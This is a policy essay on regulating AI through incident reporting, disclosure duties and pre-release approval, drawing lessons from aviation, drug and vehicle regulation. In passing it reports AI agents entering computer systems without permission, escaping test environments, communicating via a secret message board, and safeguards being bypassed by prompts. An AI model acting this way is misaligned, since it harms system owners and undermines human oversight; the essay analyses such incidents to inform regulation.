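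The slip helps a pilot if the FAA later finds that they broke a rule. The FAA still records the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot sent the report within ten days and had not violated FAA rules in the previous five years. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations and does not apply to accidents, crimes or pilots who lack the necessary skill. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

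NASA has received more than two million reports, and around 100,000 arrive in a typical recent year. It issues alerts about urgent hazards, and researchers can search a public database. However, NASA does not verify most reports, and it cannot contact reporters after removing their names. People also have more reason to file when they fear a penalty. NASA therefore warns users not to use the number of reports to measure how often something happens.

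Reporting also only helps if someone acts on the reports. After the collision near Washington that killed 67 people in January 2025, the NTSB found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Pilots had also reported close calls there through voluntary schemes. The FAA did not move the helicopter route until after the collision.

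A similar scheme for AI would suit engineers and testers, who often see near misses before their managers do. SB 53 already forbids developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. But a tester who mistakenly left an agent connected to the internet needs a different protection, because they fear the consequences of their own error and the problem may be far from catastrophic. NASA's experience suggests that such reports should go to a body that cannot fine the employer, and that the AI Office or a state attorney general should see the lessons but not the names.

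### Whether protection lets companies escape blame

A company could, however, confess to an incident and then claim immunity for it, and something similar has happened in aviation. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory checks for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. Under a separate FAA programme for companies, an airline that reports its own violation and fixes it immediately can avoid a fine. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, but Southwest made 1,451 more flights with the aircraft before inspecting them. Several had cracks. Two FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

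The programme's rules would have prevented this if the supervisor had applied them, because Southwest had not fixed the problem. But the case shows why protection for companies needs stricter limits than protection for individuals. A pilot who reports a mistake gains little from repeating it and may die if it happens again, whereas a company may save money by repeating the conduct, and its managers may never face the danger.

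A reasonable rule would protect the report but still allow the company to be punished for the conduct it describes. Under the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. In both places, investigators can still obtain the underlying logs and punish the company for what they show. A government could also reduce fines for companies that report promptly, and withdraw the reduction if the company had known about the danger earlier or kept the system running.

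Protection also has a drawback for victims, because they do not learn from a confidential report to a regulator that they have been harmed. Informing them requires separate duties to notify the public and the people affected.

### Vioxx and the limits of waiting for reports

Medicines regulators have required companies to report side effects for decades, but most harm still goes unreported. In the United States, a manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days about any side effect that is serious and unexpected. But the manufacturer usually depends on doctors or patients to tell it about the side effect, and they seldom have any duty to do so.

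Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006). The studies compared the number of reports with the number of reactions that researchers found by more thorough methods. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Even among studies of specific serious reactions, the median was 85%. At a rate of 94%, 60 reports would represent about 1,000 reactions. Regulators can't estimate the total for each drug by multiplying its reports by a fixed number, because the rate varies widely between drugs.

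Some harms are hard to spot, even for doctors willing to report them. Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller many people took for arthritis, in 1999. It withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo. About 20 million Americans had taken it. In the Lancet, David Graham of the FDA and colleagues (2005) used the medical records of 1.4 million patients to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

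Older people with arthritis often have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame a painkiller. Someone could detect the extra heart attacks only by comparing many patients who took the drug with many who did not. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for making such comparisons routinely, with access to the records of 100 million people by 2012. The system, Sentinel, leaves the records with insurers and health systems, which run the FDA's queries on their own data and return the totals.

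Better monitoring might not have been enough, because an earlier warning had not led to prompt action. A trial published in 2000 had found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart, and the FDA did not add the finding to the drug's label until 2002. The 2007 law dealt with this problem too, by giving the FDA power to order new studies and label changes after a drug was on sale.

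Suicides among chatbot users are hard to attribute to the product for the same reason as heart attacks among arthritis patients. Some people who use a chatbot every day will kill themselves for unrelated reasons, so individual reports may never show whether the product raises the risk. AI companies could investigate more easily than drug companies because the conversations are on their own servers. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed, but a regulator that could send questions to several companies, as the FDA does with Sentinel, could check whether the percentage changed after a new model came out. The regulator would need strong privacy rules because some of these conversations are as sensitive as medical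 records.

The AI Act takes a weaker approach. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data throughout the system's life and analyse it themselves. The Commission was going to set a binding template for their monitoring plans by February 2026. Under the July amendments, it will instead issue guidance by September 2027, with a template that *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes as voluntary.

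### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The closest precedent in AI is the reporting of car crashes. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. It used its existing power to demand information, so it did not have to wait for Congress to pass a new law.

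A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had a listed result, such as a death or an inflated airbag. The company doesn't have to decide whether its software was at fault, and it can't avoid reporting by blaming the driver. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. In June 2025 NHTSA extended this to five days and stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes involving driver assistance.

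The order also gave regulators a way to punish incomplete reports. In its first reports on the October 2023 crash in San Francisco, Cruise did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. These sums are small for a subsidiary of General Motors, but prosecutors did not have to prove that the car was badly designed.

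Like the drug companies, carmakers can report only what they hear about. In 2024 NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, which happens in only about 18% of crashes that police record. Other manufacturers often collect less data from their cars, so Tesla may look worse partly because it collects more. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla crash reports that had arrived months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

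Legislators could write an equally mechanical trigger for AI agents, such as any case in which an agent enters a computer system without the owner's permission. It would cover the Hugging Face incident, the Medicare breach and the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered, and no one would have to assess deception or the risk of catastrophe. It would miss the false visa applications, which a model sent through a public form, so the law would need a few more similar triggers. A company could still claim not to have known about an incident unless the law also required it to keep and search its logs.

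### Warning other governments

An incident report made to one government may be most useful to another. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the Commission and EU member states share confidential information with countries that have signed a suitable agreement, while some American state laws restrict what officials can pass on. A hospital in Sydney would gain little from a report that stayed with an agency in Illinois. Close allies can make sharing possible fairly easily with confidentiality agreements and a shared list of contacts.

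Sharing incident reports is much harder between the United States and China, where the need may be greatest. Suppose an AI agent that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese power company's systems. Chinese officials could easily mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick message explaining that it was an accident and how to block the agent might prevent retaliation. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union, although they did not generally trust each other, agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war.

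American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting produced a procedure for reporting AI incidents. Such a procedure would work only if officials on both sides were willing to use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

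An AI warning would be harder to believe than a call about a missile, because a government that had launched a cyberattack deliberately would also want to call it an accident. The government giving the warning could support its account by sharing some of the agent's logs, though these might reveal what its most advanced models can do. The two governments would do better to agree before any attack on what a warning must include, such as the addresses the agent is using and how to block it.

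## Requiring disclosure to the public and to those affected

Confidential reports to a regulator do not reach the people harmed, so a government can also require developers to tell victims what happened, warn users about a danger, or publish safety information about a product or company. These disclosures reduce harm only if someone outside the company can act on them.

| Duty | How it should reduce harm | What has to be true |
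| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling victims | They protect themselves, for example by changing passwords; companies improve security to avoid having to tell them | The notice arrives in time and explains what to do |
| Warning users | They avoid the product or use it more carefully | They understand how big the risk is, and the alternatives are not worse |
| Publishing safety information | Buyers choose safer companies; investors and journalists put pressure on the others | Experts read it, can compare companies and can find out if it is false |

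### Telling victims about a data breach

California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003, and by the end of 2009, 45 states had such a law. These laws require an organisation that loses personal data, such as Social Security numbers, to tell the people affected. People who are notified can freeze their credit files, which makes it hard for a thief to open accounts in their names.

States passed breach disclosure laws at different times, so *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare changes in identity theft complaints between states that had a law and states that did not yet have one. Using complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, the study estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%.

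That description is slightly misleading, because the complaints covered every kind of identity theft, including stolen wallets. If breaches caused 35% of thefts, the highest share the paper gives, and the laws affected only those thefts, they must have fallen by about 17%. That seems a lot, given how many people ignored breach notices. In a full draft of the paper, Romanosky and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of identity theft victims had done so. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring.

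The estimate is also fragile. An earlier version of the study found no statistically significant effect, according to HP Labs Blog's *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008). The full draft put the reduction at 5.7%, with a margin of error from 1.7% to 9.8%. The study found a clear effect about a year after a law came into force, but none at six or 18 months. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones.

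Some of the study's weaknesses could instead make these laws look less effective than they are. A new law may prompt more victims to complain, although the study uses newspaper coverage to try to adjust for this. A national company that improves its security because of California's law also protects customers in states without one, which reduces the measured difference between states.

Aniket Kesari's later study, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, used complaints going back to 2000, compared each state with a weighted mix of similar states, and separated the laws by their provisions. Requiring companies to notify consumers had little effect on its own. Laws that also required them to notify a state regulator reduced identity theft reports by about 10%, while laws that made companies send notices even for low-risk breaches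 seemed to increase reports by about 4%. The prospect of having to explain a breach to an official may therefore have reduced identity theft more than the letters did. This is only one study, and *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the effectiveness of these laws as "far from settled".

Since May 2018, the GDPR has given organisations 72 hours after becoming aware of a data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. They have to tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high. Regulators now hear about more breaches. Britain's Information Commissioner received about 14,000 reports in the first year, up from about 3,300 the year before. It required the organisation to act in only about 17.5% of the cases it closed, which suggests that many reports were unnecessary. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring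 reports to the regulator only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. There seems to be no good evidence on whether the 72-hour rule has reduced harm to the people whose data leaked.

Breach-notification laws would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face anything, because they put the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data. That rule makes sense when the intruder is a criminal. But when an AI agent breaks in, its developer may find out before the victim does, as happened with two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered. California's SB 53 requires a report to the state in some such cases, but not to the victim. A law for AI agents should therefore require the developer to tell the victim the dates of access, what the agent copied or changed, and which passwords to replace.

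### Warning users about antidepressants

In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on all antidepressants. In trials, suicidal thoughts or behaviour had been about twice as common among young patients taking the drugs as among those taking a placebo, though none died by suicide. The FDA wanted doctors to monitor young patients more closely. But untreated depression can lead to suicide, so a warning that frightened people away from treatment could do more harm than the side effect.

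*Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) looked for this harm in the records of 11 US health plans. The study projected the trends from before the warnings and compared them with what happened. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below the projection among adolescents and 24% below it among young adults. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the study used as a proxy for suicide attempts, were 22% above the projection among adolescents and 34% above it among young adults. That amounted to about 77 extra poisonings among 2.5 million young people. The number of suicides did not change.

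Much of the criticism concerns the proxy. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, note that two of the researchers who had originally tested the proxy objected to how Lu and colleagues used it. The proxy missed about 60% of suicide attempts, and in American data a third of the poisonings it counted were not attempts. Lu and colleagues had quoted a better figure from Canada. In their own check, which counted poisonings with any drug, the increase among adolescents shrank to 14% and the increase among young adults disappeared.

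Spielmans and colleagues also unfairly play down the fall in prescribing because it was less than one percentage point. Only about 2.3% of adolescents would otherwise have been taking the drugs, so prescribing fell by nearly a third.

It is less clear that the warning caused the fall. Stone, Mosholder and Hammad note in *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (2026) that prescribing fell in 2005 in every age group up to 54, including adults the warning did not mention. Popular brands were losing their patents at the time, and manufacturers cut spending on promotion by about 35% between 2004 and 2006. All three authors used to work at the FDA, and two of them contributed research to the original decision, so they are not neutral. But reduced promotion is a plausible alternative explanation, and a before-and-after study cannot easily rule it out.

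Later reviews have not settled the argument. Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, found 34 studies and kept the 11 with the strongest designs. They concluded that mental health care declined after the warnings, and that poisonings and suicides then rose markedly. Several of these researchers had also worked on the 2014 study.

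Stone and colleagues reply that suicides fell while prescribing was falling. Among girls aged 10 to 14, for example, the suicide rate was 46% lower in 2007 than in 2004. That comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because 2004 was an unusually bad year. In their own table, the 2007 rate is only about 5% lower than the 2003 rate. Still, the large increase in suicides among girls began around 2013, after prescribing had returned to its 2004 level, so a shortage of prescriptions does not easily explain it.

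The evidence that the warning achieved its main purpose is also poor. Only one study in the 2024 review measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no increase. Fewer than 5% of young patients received the monitoring the FDA recommended, according to Healio's *Youth suicide risk rose after FDA warned about antidepressants* (2024). Overall, the warnings and the publicity around them probably put some people off treatment for a few years, but the case that they caused more suicide attempts is weak. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that in Britain and the Netherlands, prescribing changed only temporarily after similar warnings, and the use of SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, doubled between 2000 and 2010.

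Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), decided in October to make its warnings more prominent. Patient leaflets will have a box pointing to the information on suicidal thoughts, and the regulator expects packs to carry a card explaining how to get help. It stressed the aim was "not to discourage use". A card that tells a worried parent whom to call is more useful than a statement that the drug may be dangerous, though regulators should measure whether people follow its advice.

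A similar problem arises with chatbots. California requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that their products may not be suitable for some minors. That gives a parent little idea of what to look out for, and a teenager who leaves one service because of a warning may move to another with weaker safeguards. The same law requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. This reminder does suggest something to do. A regulator could test different wordings on a sample of users before requiring one, which the FDA could not easily do with a printed label.

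### Publishing safety information

Publication can change what companies do even if most of the public never reads the documents. Since the late 1980s, US factories have had to publish how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. Romanosky and colleagues cite research showing that, after the first figures came out, share prices fell most at the companies that later made the biggest cuts in emissions. They also cite a study of restaurant hygiene grades, which found that inspection scores rose and food poisoning fell after the grades became public. Daniel Ho and colleagues later re-examined that result and concluded that an unrelated salmonella outbreak explained the apparent fall in illness. This evidence is mixed too, but investors and diners could compare one company's figure or grade with another's.

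AI developers publish documents that are much harder to compare. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, how it protects the model's weights and how it handles the dangers of using models internally. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and any involvement by outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027.

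The company largely decides what its framework promises, but SB 53 requires it to follow the framework and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can enforce definite promises, which gives companies a reason to make them vague. A legislature could limit the vagueness by requiring companies to report a few standard figures, such as how many times agents got out of a test environment and how long the company took to notice. These figures would need common definitions, because otherwise the company that counted most carefully would appear to have the worst record.

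The California law also leaves a gap before release, because developers do not have to publish a model report until they release the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Developers must submit to the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public does not see these summaries.

### Whistleblowers as a check on what companies publish

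Employees can often tell whether a company follows its safety framework, but outsiders who read the framework usually cannot. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report helped shape SB 53, recommended whistleblower protection and outside evaluation alongside public disclosure, under the motto "trust but verify".

In other industries, employees are an important source of such information. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied frauds at large US companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the financial regulator did. In health care the figure was 41%, probably because people who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. General whistleblower laws often protect only people who report illegal conduct. That usually includes fraud, but an AI company may be able to run a dangerous test legally.

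SB 53 therefore also protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. But the protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who noticed an agent using a secret message board, might have to rely on weaker general laws.

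Secrecy agreements can also keep people quiet. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the provision after the publicity. A law should stop companies from enforcing such agreements against people who report to a regulator, since an employee may not want to test a contract in court when most of their savings are at stake.

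The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Office also has an anonymous reporting channel. An American employee who uses the channel to report on work in California may still need protection under American law.

### When publication helps attackers

Developers have a good reason to withhold some information. If Amazon had published its prompts for getting past Fable's safeguards in June, anyone could have used them before Anthropic had a fix. A detailed description of how a company monitors its agents could also help people evade it.

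Software security researchers have long had the same problem, and they mostly deal with it by delaying publication. They tell the manufacturer about a flaw privately and give it time to release a fix before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally gives manufacturers 90 days. Without a deadline, a manufacturer that wanted to avoid embarrassment could keep asking for more time.

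An AI developer could likewise tell victims immediately, publish the basic facts within days and withhold the method until the weakness is fixed. Anthropic did roughly this in July, when it notified the affected organisations three days before publishing its account. The basic facts should include which model was involved, what it did and how long the company took to notice, none of which would usually help an attacker much.

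Some details will still be dangerous after 90 days. A company cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, so a method of making one help with an attack may keep working for years. Redacting such details is better than delaying publication. SB 53 lets companies remove material from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cyber-security, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. But nobody outside the company routinely checks whether the redactions were justified. METR was able to tell readers how much OpenAI's redactions mattered because it had seen the full text, and a regulator or independent auditor could do the same for safety frameworks.

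Security does much less to justify the secrecy of the White House framework for testing models before release. According to Axios, selected companies saw a draft and sent back changes. Officials then presented the final version at a meeting in early August but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies essentially had to rely on memory. Sources said it was still unclear who would review the models and how a company should contact the government.

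Companies had a chance to comment on the framework's rules, but the people those rules are supposed to protect still could not read them. The government may have to keep its test questions secret so that developers cannot train models to pass, but it could publish which models the framework covers, which agency reviews them and how a company can challenge a decision.

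## Requiring proof of safety before release

Reporting and disclosure rules let a company release a model first and explain it afterwards. Under pre-release approval, a company may not sell or deploy a product until an authority has accepted evidence of its safety. This shifts the burden of proof from the government to the company. An agency needs a reason to issue a stop order or bring a case, so a poorly understood product stays on sale. An approval rule keeps that product off the market until the company has addressed the doubts about it.

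### Approval, veto, access and notice

Politicians and companies use "pre-release testing" to describe very different arrangements. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the planned release date arrives and officials have doubts or have not finished testing.

| Arrangement | What the company must do | If officials still have doubts on the release date | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
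| Notification | Tell an authority about the product | The product goes on sale | EU duty to notify the Commission of the most powerful models |
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, though it may offer access | The product goes on sale | US executive order of 2 June 2026 |
| Compulsory access without a veto | Hand the product over for testing | The product goes on sale, perhaps with official advice | Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 |
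| Veto | Allow testing | The product goes on sale unless the government justifies blocking it | Senate draft reported in September 2026 |
| Approval | Prove that the product is safe | The product stays off the market | US drug law since 1962 |

Some campaigners want full approval for AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* calls for licences for the most advanced general-purpose systems, under which developers would have to prove that a system is suitable for release. The leading companies disagree even about whether there should be a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares plans that OpenAI and Anthropic published eight days apart. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model, whereas under Anthropic's plan the government could block or reverse a deployment.

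### From sulfanilamide to thalidomide

American law at first required no safety check before a drug was sold, then allowed the government to block a new drug, and later required government approval before sale. In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous industrial solvent. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test whether it was toxic, and no law required such a test. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

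FDA inspectors tracked down most of the remaining stock. They could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it had none. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no grounds to act.

The following June, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. However, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the deadline, so an overworked reviewer could let a drug through by doing nothing.

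Thalidomide nearly went on sale in the United States under a rule that let companies sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. A West German company had sold it since 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence thin and repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company withdrew its application in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe limb defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

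A few of them were American. While it waited, the company had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for what it described as research. The law required neither the FDA's permission nor the patients' consent, and many doctors kept no record of who had taken the tablets.

In October 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, so a drug could go on sale only once the FDA had approved it. Congress also gave the FDA control over drug trials on people and generally required patients to consent to them. The most expensive change required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked, with "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies. This requirement had little to do with the disaster, since thalidomide was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies' prices and exaggerated claims since 1959, and the scandal gave him the votes he needed.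 But proof of benefit does help a safety regulator, because severe side effects can be acceptable in a cancer drug only if it works.

### What a drug company has to show

Before giving a new drug to anyone, the company tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for the first trial. The FDA has 30 days to object and can halt a trial later. The company then normally goes through three phases:

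- **Phase 1** involves roughly 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. The company has to find out what dose people can tolerate and how the body processes the drug.
- **Phase 2** involves up to several hundred patients with the disease. The company looks for signs that the drug works, chooses a dose and records short-term side effects.
- **Phase 3** usually involves 300 to 3,000 patients. The company typically assigns them at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, and must show that the drug does better on an outcome chosen in advance.

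The FDA then reviews all the evidence, including the proposed label, which states who should take the drug and for what. The FDA estimates that roughly 70% of drugs get past phase 1, a third of those get past phase 2, and 25–30% of the remainder get past phase 3, which means about 6% of the drugs that start phase 1 get past all three. Most failures therefore happen while only a few hundred people have taken the drug.

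Even a large trial can miss rare harm. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of seeing a single case. Harm can also go unnoticed when it is a common condition, as with the heart attacks among Vioxx patients. An approval system therefore still needs monitoring after release.

### Peltzman's case against the 1962 law

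The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the efficacy requirement had cost patients more than it saved them. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, using a statistical model based on the size of the drug market in earlier years. The model predicted that new drugs would have kept arriving at about the old rate, so he attributed nearly all of the shortfall to the law.

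To value the missing drugs, Peltzman used prices and prescriptions to estimate how much more each year's new drugs were worth to patients than they cost. If the law had been keeping useless drugs off the market, doctors should have become disillusioned with drugs from before 1962 more often than with later ones, but he found little sign of this. He concluded that the law had the same effect on patients as a 5–10% tax on all their drug spending.

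One objection is that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962 and also fell in other countries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had no efficacy requirement in the 1960s. For the same research spending, the number of new drugs fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They concluded that regulation had roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug in the United States. This effect is large, but it leaves much of the decline to be explained by other causes, such as companies running out of easy discoveries.

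Peltzman's valuation is less reliable, because he used what doctors prescribed as a measure of what helped patients. After 1962 the FDA had outside experts review the drugs it had allowed onto the market on safety evidence alone. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing some of them for decades, so the market had not removed them as Peltzman assumed it would. There is good evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but Peltzman did not show that patients were worse off overall.

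### What happened when approval got faster

For years, American patients waited longer than British patients for many new drugs. Critics of the FDA often cited beta-blockers, heart drugs that were widely used in Britain years earlier. But the manufacturer of one beta-blocker, practolol, withdrew it from general use a few years after it went on sale in Britain in 1970, because it had seriously damaged some patients' eyes.

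In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in exchange the FDA agreed to deadlines for its reviews. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2012) found that the FDA's first review of a new drug took a median of 303 days in the following decade, compared with 366 at the European regulator. Companies still had to prove that their drugs worked, so much of the earlier delay must have come from a shortage of staff.

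Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews gave patients 140,000 to 310,000 extra years of life. They estimated that patients lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. But deadlines may have made reviewers less careful. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the size of that effect is uncertain, and the FDA disputed some of the data.

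Regulators have also sped up access by accepting weaker evidence. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases because they improve an indirect measure, such as tumour size, on condition that the company later confirms a real benefit. A 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* examined 46 such cancer approvals that were more than five years old. Only 20 had confirmatory trials showing that patients lived longer or better.

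AI regulators can copy the improvement in staffing fairly safely, but they would probably also have to accept weaker evidence from the start, which is riskier.

### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

A safety test can pass dangerous models or block safe ones, and reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. Suppose companies want to release 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and a regulator's test catches 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. The test would block 8 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, and pass 2 dangerous models and 81 safe ones.

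The test cuts the share of dangerous models among those on the market from 10% to 2.4%, but more than half of the models it blocks are safe. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a dangerous model does. If blocking a safe model costs the public and the company $500 million in lost benefits, the 9 wrong refusals cost $4.5 billion. The test then pays for itself only if the dangerous models it blocks would each have done more than about $560 million of harm on average.

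Suppose the regulator used a stricter test that catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly fails 30% of safe ones. It would stop one more dangerous model but also block 18 more safe ones.

| Harm done by each dangerous model | Net benefit of the first test | Net benefit of the stricter test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | −$3.7 billion | −$12.6 billion |
| $2 billion | $11.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
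| $100 billion | $795.5 billion | $886.5 billion |

If the harm is small, the regulator should run neither test. If the harm is $2 billion, the first test is better, and if it is $100 billion, the stricter test is better. This is the best argument for requiring approval only for the few models that could help with something like a biological attack.

The first test is also harder to justify when fewer models are dangerous. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, the test would be worthwhile only if that model would do more than about $6.2 billion of harm. A wrong refusal need not be permanent, however. If a quick retest cut the cost of each wrong refusal to $50 million, and 10 models in 100 were dangerous, the first test would be worthwhile if each dangerous model would do more than about $56 million of harm.

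Officials are under more pressure to avoid approving a harmful product than to avoid blocking a useful one. The victims of a bad approval can be identified and appear on television, while people who would have benefited from a blocked product usually never find out. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that no congressional committee had ever investigated his agency for failing to approve a drug. An AI regulator would have the same reason to be too strict, unless the law required it to publish its refusals and how long each one took.

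### What governments have proposed for AI

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up voluntary testing. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The order covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. It says that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or clearance.

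The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The threshold comes from a classified testing process, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the secrecy could let the government widen its reviews without telling the public. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had declined to sign a similar draft because he worried about slowing innovation. The draft differed substantively only in allowing 90 days of access.

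Davis Wright Tremaine also asked whether voluntary reviews might turn into "soft mandates". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department suspended Fable, and the model returned only once officials were satisfied. A developer that knows this can happen may find it hard to refuse a voluntary test. It also lacks the protections a licensing law would normally offer, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal.

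Congress has considered making access compulsory. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes his Secure AI Development Act as creating a "mandatory secure testing environment". King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that a developer would have to give the NSA a working copy of the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, but could ignore the guidance the NSA offered after testing. The bill does not specify what happens if testing takes longer or the two sides disagree about the results.

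A developer that refused access would have to pay at least $100,000 for each day the model was available, after a warning and seven days to comply. At the minimum rate that is $36.5 million a year, which a leading developer could easily afford. A later Senate bill would have required 45 days of access, but opponents blocked it in September. The extra time would allow more thorough tests, but officials could act on a bad result only if they had the power to veto the release.

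Another group of senators has discussed a government veto over AI models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

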